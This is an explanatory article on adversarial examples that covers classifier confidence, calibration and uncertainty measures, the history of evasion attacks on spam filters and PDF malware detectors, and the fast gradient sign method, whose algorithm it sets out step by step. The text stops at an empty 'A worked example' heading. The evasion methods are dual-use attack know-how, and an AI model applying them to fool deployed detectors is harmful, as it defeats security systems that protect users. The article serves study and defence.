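# Adversarial examples, the fast gradient sign method and the reliability of model confidence

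## What do a classifier's confidence and uncertainty mean?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In a photograph, the change may be too small for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which makes such an input with a single gradient computation. The networks they attacked often gave the wrong answer a high probability. This is a problem beyond the loss of accuracy, because people and machines use a model's stated probability to decide whether to act on its answer.

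### From an input to a probability

A classifier assigns an input to one of K classes. The input is a list of numbers; for a greyscale image, one brightness value per pixel. A neural network passes this list through a chain of layers. In the plainest kind, which the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) builds up in code, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets and applies a simple non-linear function, such as the one that replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer produces one score per class. Practitioners call these scores logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

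probability of class k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)),

where z_k is the logit of class k. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the model's confidence, here 0.665.

Doubling all three logits leaves the winning class unchanged but raises its confidence from 0.665 to 0.867. Confidence therefore depends on the overall scale of the logits, which has no effect on the choice of class. The softmax also returns K positive numbers that sum to one for any input, including an image of static or of an object that belongs to none of the K classes. Nothing in the formula ensures that predictions made with a confidence of 0.665 are right 66.5% of the time.

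If the number has that meaning, the meaning comes from training. Developers feed the network labelled examples and compute a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.665 on the correct class gives a loss of 0.41, and a probability of 0.090 gives a loss of 2.41. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Training subtracts a small multiple of this gradient from the weights and repeats the step on successive batches of examples. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, sets out this loop.

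The same loss also has a gradient with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel while the weights stay fixed. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first, can compute both this gradient and the weight gradient. For a single-layer model with weight matrix W and input x, let p be the vector of predicted probabilities and y the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The loss changes with the logits at the rate p − y, and both gradients depend on this error. The weight gradient is (p − y)xᵀ, and the input gradient is Wᵀ(p − y). A developer steps against the weight gradient to lower the loss over many examples, while an attacker steps along the input gradient to raise the loss on one example without changing the model.

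### Calibration and its measures

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of them are correct. Perfect calibration requires this match at every level of confidence.

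A test set seldom has many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), is calculated by grouping predictions into bins by confidence. ECE is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at a confidence of 0.95, of which 48 are right, and 40 at 0.65, of which 28 are right. Accuracy is 0.80 in the upper bin and 0.70 in the lower one, so the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The model is overconfident in the upper bin and slightly underconfident in the lower one, but the two errors do not cancel because ECE ignores the sign of each gap.

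ECE depends on the choice of bins, and a useless model can get a perfect score. On a balanced two-class problem, for example, a classifier that always gives both classes a probability of 0.5 is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. Researchers therefore also report proper scoring rules. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) defines a scoring rule as proper when, in expectation, only the true probabilities achieve the best score. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is one such rule, and for a classifier it is the cross-entropy loss measured on test data. The Brier score, another proper rule, averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest) over the K classes.

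NLL penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. With two classes, a probability of 0.5 on the correct class gives an NLL of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25, while a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61 and 0.98. The Brier score cannot exceed 1 in this case, but NLL grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero, so a few confident errors can dominate a model's average NLL. Some writers sum over the classes in the Brier score instead of averaging, which multiplies every value by K.

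Guo and colleagues found that the accurate networks of 2017 were badly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy, while a five-layer network with a 1990s design was close to calibrated. To explain this, they proposed that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities closer to one. In one run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the test NLL got worse. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a single number chosen on held-out data, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class.

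The finding describes current networks less well than earlier ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) re-examined it on newer families of models, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), concludes that modern networks are often better calibrated without any correction than the ones that prompted this literature. But calibration is an average over inputs from some source, and temperature scaling assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the held-out data. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that a network that is well calibrated on such data can still be confidently wrong when the inputs change. An attacker chooses the input, so a low ECE on ordinary photographs does not limit how confident the network can be when it misclassifies a photograph altered to fool it.

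### Uncertainty about the data and uncertainty about the model

A confidence of 0.5 can arise in two ways. A smudged digit may be as likely to be a 4 as a 9, and more training data would not change that. This is called data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. The training data may also not settle how to classify inputs of this type, so that several models fit the data equally well but give different predictions for this input. This uncertainty about which model is right is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it.

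The standard way to separate them uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is: H = −Σ p_k log p_k. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and greatest when all classes are equally likely. Given several plausible models, average their predicted probabilities and take the entropy of the average. This is the predictive entropy, and it measures total uncertainty. It splits exactly:

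predictive entropy = expected entropy + mutual information.

Expected entropy is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, and researchers interpret it as data uncertainty. Mutual information is the rest of the total entropy. It comes from disagreement among the models, and researchers use it to measure epistemic uncertainty. The table gives an example with two equally weighted models and two classes, A and B. Its values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

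| Probability of A from each model | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When one model gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, almost all the uncertainty comes from their disagreement. When both give 0.5, they don't disagree at all. The predictive entropy is 0.693 in both cases, so the averaged prediction alone can't distinguish them. The case where both models give 0.99 is the worrying one for security. If the true class is B, both models are wrong, but every column shows near certainty, and disagreement can't reveal an error that the models share.

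Models that assign class A probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 favour opposite classes, but their mutual information is only 0.082 nats. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, regard this sort of behaviour as a defect in mutual information as a measure of ignorance. They argue that such a measure should be highest at complete ignorance, which is usually represented by treating every probability of A between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Mutual information is about 0.193 nats in that case, but 0.693 when half the models are certain of A and half are certain of B. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the split between data and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the choice of model and input features. Mutual information is best read as a measure of one kind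 of disagreement between models, and a low value does not prove that a model has learned what it needs.

All of this presupposes several plausible models, and three methods of getting them recur in the literature.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set of weights. Training uses the data to update a prior distribution, and the network predicts by averaging over the updated distribution. The exact calculation is infeasible for neural networks, so practitioners approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the closest approximation in common use, samples whole sets of weights, but *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) puts its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights.

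Monte Carlo dropout takes much less computation. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing this after training and runs the same input through the network repeatedly, so each pass uses a slightly different network.

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, commonly five, each trained from a different random start. Training and running it takes several times as much computation as a single network. Networks trained from different starts tend to reach distinct solutions, whereas dropout produces variations on one solution. Gillis and Trappenberg think this is why deep ensembles have generally given better uncertainty estimates than dropout on shifted data, though they note that the advantage shrinks once the individual networks are calibrated.

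### Acting on confidence

In selective prediction, the system returns the classifier's answer when uncertainty is below a threshold and abstains otherwise. Feng and colleagues use predictive entropy as the uncertainty; the simplest systems use the softmax confidence and accept predictions above a cut-off. Coverage is the share of inputs that receive an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the calibration example above, accepting only the predictions at 0.95 gives a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 20%. The error rate with no abstention is 24%, so abstaining on 40% of inputs lowers it by only four percentage points.

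Moving the threshold traces a curve of risk against coverage, and a designer has to choose a point on it. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose. The designer can cap the risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, took the first approach with an image classifier that was right on 93.5% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They set a target error rate of at most 1%, to be met with 99.9% probability. Using only softmax confidence, their method answered on 78.6% of the held-out images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong.

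A softmax score can rank ordinary inputs very well, even if it is not a trustworthy probability. But a guarantee based on a score threshold holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the images used to set the threshold, and an attacker can supply inputs from outside that distribution.

Misplaced confidence can do harm when a system uses confidence to decide whether a prediction needs checking. Guo and colleagues give two examples: a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector is unsure, and a diagnostic system should pass doubtful cases to a doctor. The doctor can catch a mistake made with low confidence, but a case misdiagnosed with 0.99 confidence is not passed on, and anyone who does see the high number has less reason to check.

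### The size of a change and the attacker's knowledge

Whether a change is slight depends on how one measures it. The max norm of a perturbation is its largest change to any single input value. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a max norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 on both measures. The first change is therefore smaller by the max norm but larger by the Euclidean norm, so a claim of robustness means little without a stated norm. The perturbation budget, written epsilon, is the largest change that the attacker may make in that norm. For scale, Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an ordinary 8-bit image discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, about 0.004.

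The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker in its taxonomy of attacks as one with full knowledge of the system, including any defences. Such an attacker can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit inputs and observe the results, which can include the confidence as well as the predicted class. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and might, for example, know the architecture but not the weights. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical. It treats the white-box case as a test against the worst adversary, and a defence that works only while its design is secret fails that test.

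## How were adversarial examples discovered?

### Spam filters

Spammers were disguising their messages to get past machine-learning filters about a decade before researchers fooled large image classifiers. Filters in the early 2000s usually used naive Bayes, which gives each word a positive weight if it is more common in spam and a negative weight if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message when the weights add up to more than a threshold. A spammer can lower the total without changing the sales pitch by adding words that are common in legitimate mail.

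*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer gains if a message gets through but incurs a penalty for each change made to it. The spammer's best move is the "minimum cost camouflage", the altered message that gets past the filter with the smallest total penalty. Finding it exactly is as hard as the knapsack problem, but rounding the weights to whole numbers makes a close approximation quick to compute. In a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 when the messages were unaltered, all 481 when a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the spammer could only replace words with synonyms.

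Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's disguises. For each incoming message, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this one. The number of missed spam messages fell to 93 when the spammer added words and to 164 when the spammer used synonyms. The result depends on the strong assumption that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer plays the predicted strategy. When the two sides kept responding to each other, they never settled on fixed strategies. Words that worked in one round became less useful in the next and useful again later.

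Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their attacker can only submit messages and see the verdicts. Starting with one blocked and one accepted message, the attacker changes the features of the first into those of the second, one at a time, until the verdict flips. The last two versions lie on either side of the boundary and differ in a single feature. The attacker then measures how much each of the other features must change to flip the verdict, which reveals their relative weights. For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that a manageable number of queries is enough to evade the filter with a change as close to the smallest possible as the attacker likes. For features that are either present or absent, such as words, a related procedure finds an evasion that takes at most twice the minimum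 number of changes.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they also measured what such attacks would take in practice, using two filters trained on half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. An attacker with no feedback could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer, and one who could send test messages needed only 30. The more accurate filter missed 31% less spam than the other, naive Bayes, but was not clearly safer against these attacks. Adding the word that most strongly indicated legitimate mail could offset 63% of the amount by which a typical message it blocked exceeded the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

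### Gradient attacks on malware detectors

These attacks exploited linear classifiers, which give each feature a fixed weight, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist them. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe how Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files in 2013. Šrndić and Laskov's most aggressive strategy succeeded on 0.025% of the files, and they attributed this robustness to the classifier's complex nonlinear transformation. Biggio and Roli argue that the strategy was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure revealed little about whether the detector would withstand an attack designed for a nonlinear one.

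Biggio, Corona and colleagues built such an attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper of 2013 that they reposted in 2017. Their classifier computes a score g(x), which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and solves

minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d is a distance and d_max the perturbation budget. This differs from the camouflage of 2004, which stops as soon as it crosses the boundary. Biggio and colleagues argued that a defender can defeat borderline cases by moving the threshold slightly. A sensible attacker therefore spends the whole budget on making the wrong answer as confident as possible.

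The attacker computes the gradient of g with respect to the input and takes a short step in the direction that lowers g. If the step leaves the permitted region, the attacker moves the input back to the region's edge. These steps are repeated until g stops falling. The descent can get stuck, or move into regions without training data, where the value of g is arbitrary. Biggio and colleagues therefore added an optional "mimicry" term, which moves the input towards regions where legitimate examples are dense.

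They first tried the attack on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. The target was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates classes by the widest margin it can, trained on 100 images to distinguish 3s from 7s. The attack could change an image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, an average of 6.4 out of 255 per pixel. Without mimicry, the altered 3 looked only slightly like a 7, but the SVM reliably misclassified it. Adding mimicry turned the image into a visible blend of the two digits.

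The PDF detectors counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in a file. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues allowed only additions. They set each detector to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate files. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past the linear SVM. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so the attack raised the count of the most influential keyword to its cap and then moved on to the next. An SVM with a nonlinear kernel, which scores a file by its similarity to individual training examples, took somewhat more added keywords to evade.

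Neural networks looked much more robust only because the plain attack stalled. The network's output was a sigmoid, g = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), so its gradient contained the factor g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but about 0.001 when g is 0.999. The score was therefore almost flat around files that the network confidently labelled malicious, and the descent stopped after a few steps. Adding the mimicry term gave the descent a direction to follow, and many more files evaded detection.

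An attacker without access to the detector could still succeed. Biggio and colleagues trained a stand-in on 100 files labelled by the target detector, attacked the stand-in and submitted the resulting files to the target. Without mimicry, this worked only slightly less often than a direct attack. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, credits these experiments with the first evidence that nonlinear malware detectors are vulnerable to such attacks. Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

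### Invisible changes to photographs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were trying to interpret what deep networks had learned, not to study attacks, according to Biggio and Roli. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would change the label a network gave it. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posted in December 2013, called the altered images "adversarial examples".

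Given an image x with m values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they looked for the perturbation r that solves

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The last condition, the box constraint, keeps the result a valid image. The condition on the label makes the problem hard, because f jumps from one label to another and offers no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

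minimize c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The loss is low when the network gives the target label l a high probability. Szegedy and colleagues minimized the sum of this loss and c times the size of the perturbation, using box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. A large c keeps the perturbation small but may fail to change the label, while a small c makes the label l more likely but allows a larger perturbation. They therefore solved the problem for a series of values of c. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates the aim of this search as finding the c that gives the adversarial example closest to the original input. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they sought the minimum c, but in their sum the closest example comes from the largest c that still produces l.

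The method would find the closest adversarial example if the loss were convex. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the example it finds is close but may not be the closest. The method also takes many gradient computations per image.

The best-known demonstration used AlexNet, a convolutional network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. Szegedy and colleagues altered correctly classified photographs so that AlexNet labeled them "ostrich, Struthio camelus". They said they picked the published examples at random. Over 64 images, the root mean square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They reported finding an adversarial example for every image they tried and every network they studied.

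On MNIST they measured how much distortion it took to bring a model's accuracy on its training images down to zero.

| Model | Test error | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network with layers of 100, 100 and 10 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network with layers of 200, 200 and 10 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
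| Autoencoder features with a linear classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights. The strongest setting more than doubled the distortion needed to fool the model, but it also nearly tripled the test error. The two ordinary networks made far fewer mistakes on clean digits than the linear models, yet they were about as easy to fool as the most easily fooled linear model. Depth can't be the whole cause, since models with no hidden layer have the same weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed this point a year later.

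### The same examples fool other networks

If a perturbation worked only because of chance features of one training run, it should have little effect on another network. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C both had layers of 100, 100 and 10 units, while B had layers of 123, 456 and 10. They then distorted test images to fool one network and gave those images to the other two.

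| Test images | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, amplified | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for C, amplified | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

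The minimally distorted images that fooled A raised C's error only slightly, to 5.9%, which is less than four points above its error on unaltered images. This is to be expected, because minimal perturbations move images just past A's decision boundary, and C's boundary lies in a slightly different place. Pushing the images further in the same direction, to a distortion of 0.1, raised C's error to 43%, whereas its error with random noise of that size was 2.7%. The two networks were therefore sensitive to changes in many of the same directions, even though they had no training images in common. Goodfellow and colleagues later attributed this to the networks' nearly linear behaviour.

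In an earlier experiment, on models that shared their training data, images made for the two ordinary networks and the autoencoder had little effect on the linear model with very strong weight decay. Its error on them was 21% to 25%, but it already got 21.2% of unaltered training images wrong. Images made for that linear model, with a distortion of 0.14, transferred strongly to the two ordinary networks, giving them errors of 48% and 47%, compared with about 5% for random noise of 0.3.

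Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the full range from black to white. People can hardly read the resulting digits, but accuracy was still 51%. An adversarial distortion of 0.063, about one-sixteenth as large, reduced a network's accuracy to zero on images that were still easy to read. The direction of a perturbation evidently matters far more than its size, and random sampling almost never finds a harmful direction.

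### Lipschitz bounds and the rational numbers

To see how a small change at the input could become a large one at the output, Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much each layer can magnify a change. A layer φ_k has Lipschitz constant L_k if, for every input x and perturbation r,

‖φ_k(x) − φ_k(x + r)‖ ≤ L_k‖r‖.

For a layer that multiplies by a matrix and sets negative results to zero, L_k is at most the matrix's largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Setting negatives to zero doesn't raise this bound, because it never increases the distance between two vectors. Multiplying the bounds for all the layers gives the bound for the whole network.

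The bounds on how much AlexNet's eight layers can stretch a perturbation were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Leaving normalization layers aside, their product is about 793,000. If the correct class leads the runner-up by 10 in the logits, the label is guaranteed to stay the same only if the perturbation's Euclidean norm is below about 0.000009. Changing one pixel value by a single step in an 8-bit image has a norm of 0.004. But multiplying the bounds assumes that a perturbation stretched as far as possible by one layer also points in the direction that the next layer stretches most, which may not be true. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large ones don't prove that any exist. They suggested penalizing large bounds during training, and acknowledged that their analysis was not meant to explain transfer.

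A network's good accuracy on test images seems to conflict with the existence of a misclassified image very close to almost every one of them. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image seldom finds. They conjectured that these examples are so improbable that test sets almost never contain one, yet are dense, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers. There is a rational number between any two real numbers, but a number drawn at random from an interval is almost certainly irrational.

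The comparison explains how both facts could be true. Test error is an average over the data, and a set of negligible probability contributes nothing to it, wherever its members lie. Taken literally, though, the conjecture can't be right for these networks. Their logits change continuously with the input, so if the correct class has the highest logit at some image, it also has the highest logit at every image close enough to it. Adversarial examples can be too close to such an image for people to notice the difference, but not arbitrarily close. Szegedy and colleagues presented the idea only as a possible explanation, and said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

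*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), a set of slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a simpler explanation. It describes the Lipschitz argument as unpersuasive because that argument concerns a global property, while the failures are local. Even ten million training images leave large gaps in a space with so many dimensions, and the training objective rewards correct answers at those images without requiring smooth behaviour in the gaps. This helps explain why adversarial examples exist, but not why networks trained on different images fail in the same directions.

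Szegedy and colleagues also mixed a continually renewed pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a small MNIST network. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for carefully applied dropout. The improvement appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers as well as the images. They measured this error on ordinary test images and did not report whether the network had become harder to fool.

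### Who came first?

Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that the study of adversarial machine learning began with the finding by Szegedy and colleagues, which they date to 2014. They trace the field to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and mention still earlier work on fooling fingerprint readers with plastic-like moulds. In their view, deep learning researchers then rediscovered much that was already known, including attacks through stand-in models and gradient steps that return to an allowed region. Biggio and Roli have a stake in the matter, as co-authors of the 2013 evasion paper, but the record supports them on the order of events. Goodfellow gives the same order in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* (2017), a slide presentation that lists the attack on spam filters first, then the one by Biggio and colleagues on neural networks, and then the work on ImageNet, which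 Goodfellow co-authored. *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018), an online notebook last updated in July 2025, still refers to the paper by Szegedy and colleagues as the first on the subject.

Goodfellow's entry for the paper by Szegedy and colleagues reads "fool ImageNet classifiers imperceptibly", and the imperceptibility was new. Spammers and malware authors add words or objects that anyone who inspects the file can find, since they care only that the message still sells or the malicious code still runs. Szegedy and colleagues changed photographs so slightly that people saw the same picture, but the best image classifiers of the day failed on them. Security researchers could see this as another evasion attack, but it was also evidence against the view that high test accuracy showed a network had learned what objects look like. The altered photographs also fooled networks trained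 on different images, which made the failures hard to dismiss as overfitting.

The two lines of work also differ in how confident the errors they look for are. An exact solution to the minimum-distance problem lies on the decision boundary, where the two leading classes tie, so the wrong class has a probability of at most 0.5. Biggio and colleagues instead set a limit on the size of the perturbation and searched for the most confident error within it. Biggio and Roli argue that minimal perturbations are suited to measuring a model's sensitivity, while a security test should assume an attacker who uses the largest perturbation allowed. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues also set a fixed limit, but replaced the iterative search with a single step.

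## How does the fast gradient sign method work?

The fast gradient sign method treats a network's loss as a linear function of the image. This approximation is nearly accurate for small enough changes to the image, and it gives an attacker a much easier problem to solve exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues published the solution, a one-line formula, in December 2014.

### From the gradient to the perturbation

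Let x be an input with n values, y its correct label and J(x, y) the loss, with the network's weights held fixed. The attacker looks for the perturbation η that solves

maximize J(x + η, y) subject to |η_i| ≤ ε for every input value i.

The loss of a neural network has no simple shape, so this problem has no formula for an answer. Near x, however, the loss is approximately

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g_1η_1 + … + g_nη_n,

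where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The term J(x, y) doesn't depend on η, which leaves only the sum to maximize. The max norm limits each η_i separately, and each term of the sum contains just one of them, so the attacker can maximize the terms one at a time. If g_i is positive, the best choice is η_i = ε. If g_i is negative, it is −ε. Either way the term adds ε|g_i| to the loss. Where g_i is exactly zero the choice makes no difference, and Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, leave such inputs unchanged. The whole perturbation is

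η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε(|g_1| + … + |g_n|).

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry. These sizes don't matter under a max-norm limit, which applies to each input separately, so the attacker has no reason to change any input by less than the limit, even one that hardly affects the loss. Under other norms, the inputs share a single limit, so a larger change to one leaves less for the rest. Lyu and colleagues solved the same linear problem for a family of norms, and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the corresponding rise in the loss. The table applies these results to a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.01) and a limit of 0.1.

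| Limit on the perturbation | Best perturbation | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Max norm at most 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.071 |
| Euclidean norm at most 0.1 | (0.093, −0.037, 0.002) | 0.054 |
| Sum of absolute changes at most 0.1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.050 |

With a Euclidean limit, the best perturbation is ε times the gradient divided by its own length, so each input changes in proportion to its influence. Researchers usually call this version the fast gradient method, without "sign", as *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains. With a limit on the sum of absolute changes, the attacker puts the whole change into the most influential input.

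### The algorithm

In practice the attack takes four steps:

1. Run the network forward on x and compute the loss for the label y.
2. Backpropagate the loss to the input to get the gradient g.
3. Add ε to every input value with a positive gradient and subtract ε from every value with a negative one.
4. Clip the result, so that any value outside the valid range moves back to the nearest end of it.

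The original formula stops at the third step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, spell out the clipping for pixels between 0 and 255:

clipped value = min{255, x_i + ε, max{0, x_i − ε, x'_i}},

where x'_i is the value before clipping. After a single step only the 0 and the 255 matter, because no value has moved by more than ε. Clipping doesn't spoil the solution of the linear problem: each input still has an interval of permitted values, and the clipped value is the end of that interval in the harmful direction. It can weaken the attack, though. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are already at 0, and those that the attack would darken stay as they are.

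The fast gradient sign method needs only one forward and one backward pass per image, whereas the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues needs many gradient computations. Lyu and colleagues estimate that generating a fast gradient sign perturbation for every training example roughly doubles training time.

The method trades reliability for speed. Kurakin and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee a misclassification, since the true loss can curve away from its linear approximation within the budget. When the attack does succeed, it seldom finds the closest adversarial example, because it moves almost every input by the full ε even where a tenth of that would be enough. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes the method as designed for speed, not optimality. It is a weak attack by current standards, but *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches* notes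 that it remains highly effective against models trained without a defence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection systems, counts it among the most widely used evasion attacks.

### Choosing the wrong answer

The basic method pushes the input away from the correct class without choosing where it ends up. That is good enough for ten digits. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them nearly alike, and Kurakin and colleagues found that the resulting mistakes could be dull, such as one breed of sled dog for another. An attacker who wants a particular label t lowers the loss for t instead of raising the loss for y:

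x' = x − ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)).

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses as the target either a random class or the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which usually has little in common with the true class. Targeted and untargeted attacks are also used on data other than photographs. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), for example, compares them on networks that identify a radio device from its signal. With only two classes, the targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because lowering the probability of one class raises that of the other.

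### Logistic regression, where the method is exact

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier with two classes, here labelled 1 and −1. It computes a score s = w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n + b, and the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The loss on an input with label y is log(1 + e^(−ys)). Its gradient with respect to the input is −y times a positive number times the weights w. Taking the sign removes the positive number, so the perturbation is −εy sign(w), and the score moves towards the wrong class by

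ε(|w_1| + … + |w_n|).

No perturbation within the max-norm limit can move the score further than this. The loss depends on the input only through ys and always rises when ys falls, so the method finds the most damaging perturbation for any ε. The loss under attack is log(1 + exp(ε(|w_1| + … + |w_n|) − ys)). Goodfellow and colleagues multiply both terms of the exponent by y, which is correct for y = 1 but would make the attack lower the loss for y = −1.

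"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test of the attack on a logistic regression model that distinguishes 3s from 7s in MNIST. The model got 1.6% of the unaltered digits wrong. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, it got 99% of the altered digits wrong. The perturbation was based only on the signs of the model's weights, and people could not see anything in it to do with 3s or 7s.

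The guarantee doesn't extend to a softmax classifier with three or more classes, even if it has only one layer. Each wrong class has its own weights, and usually no single perturbation lines up with all of them.

### A worked example

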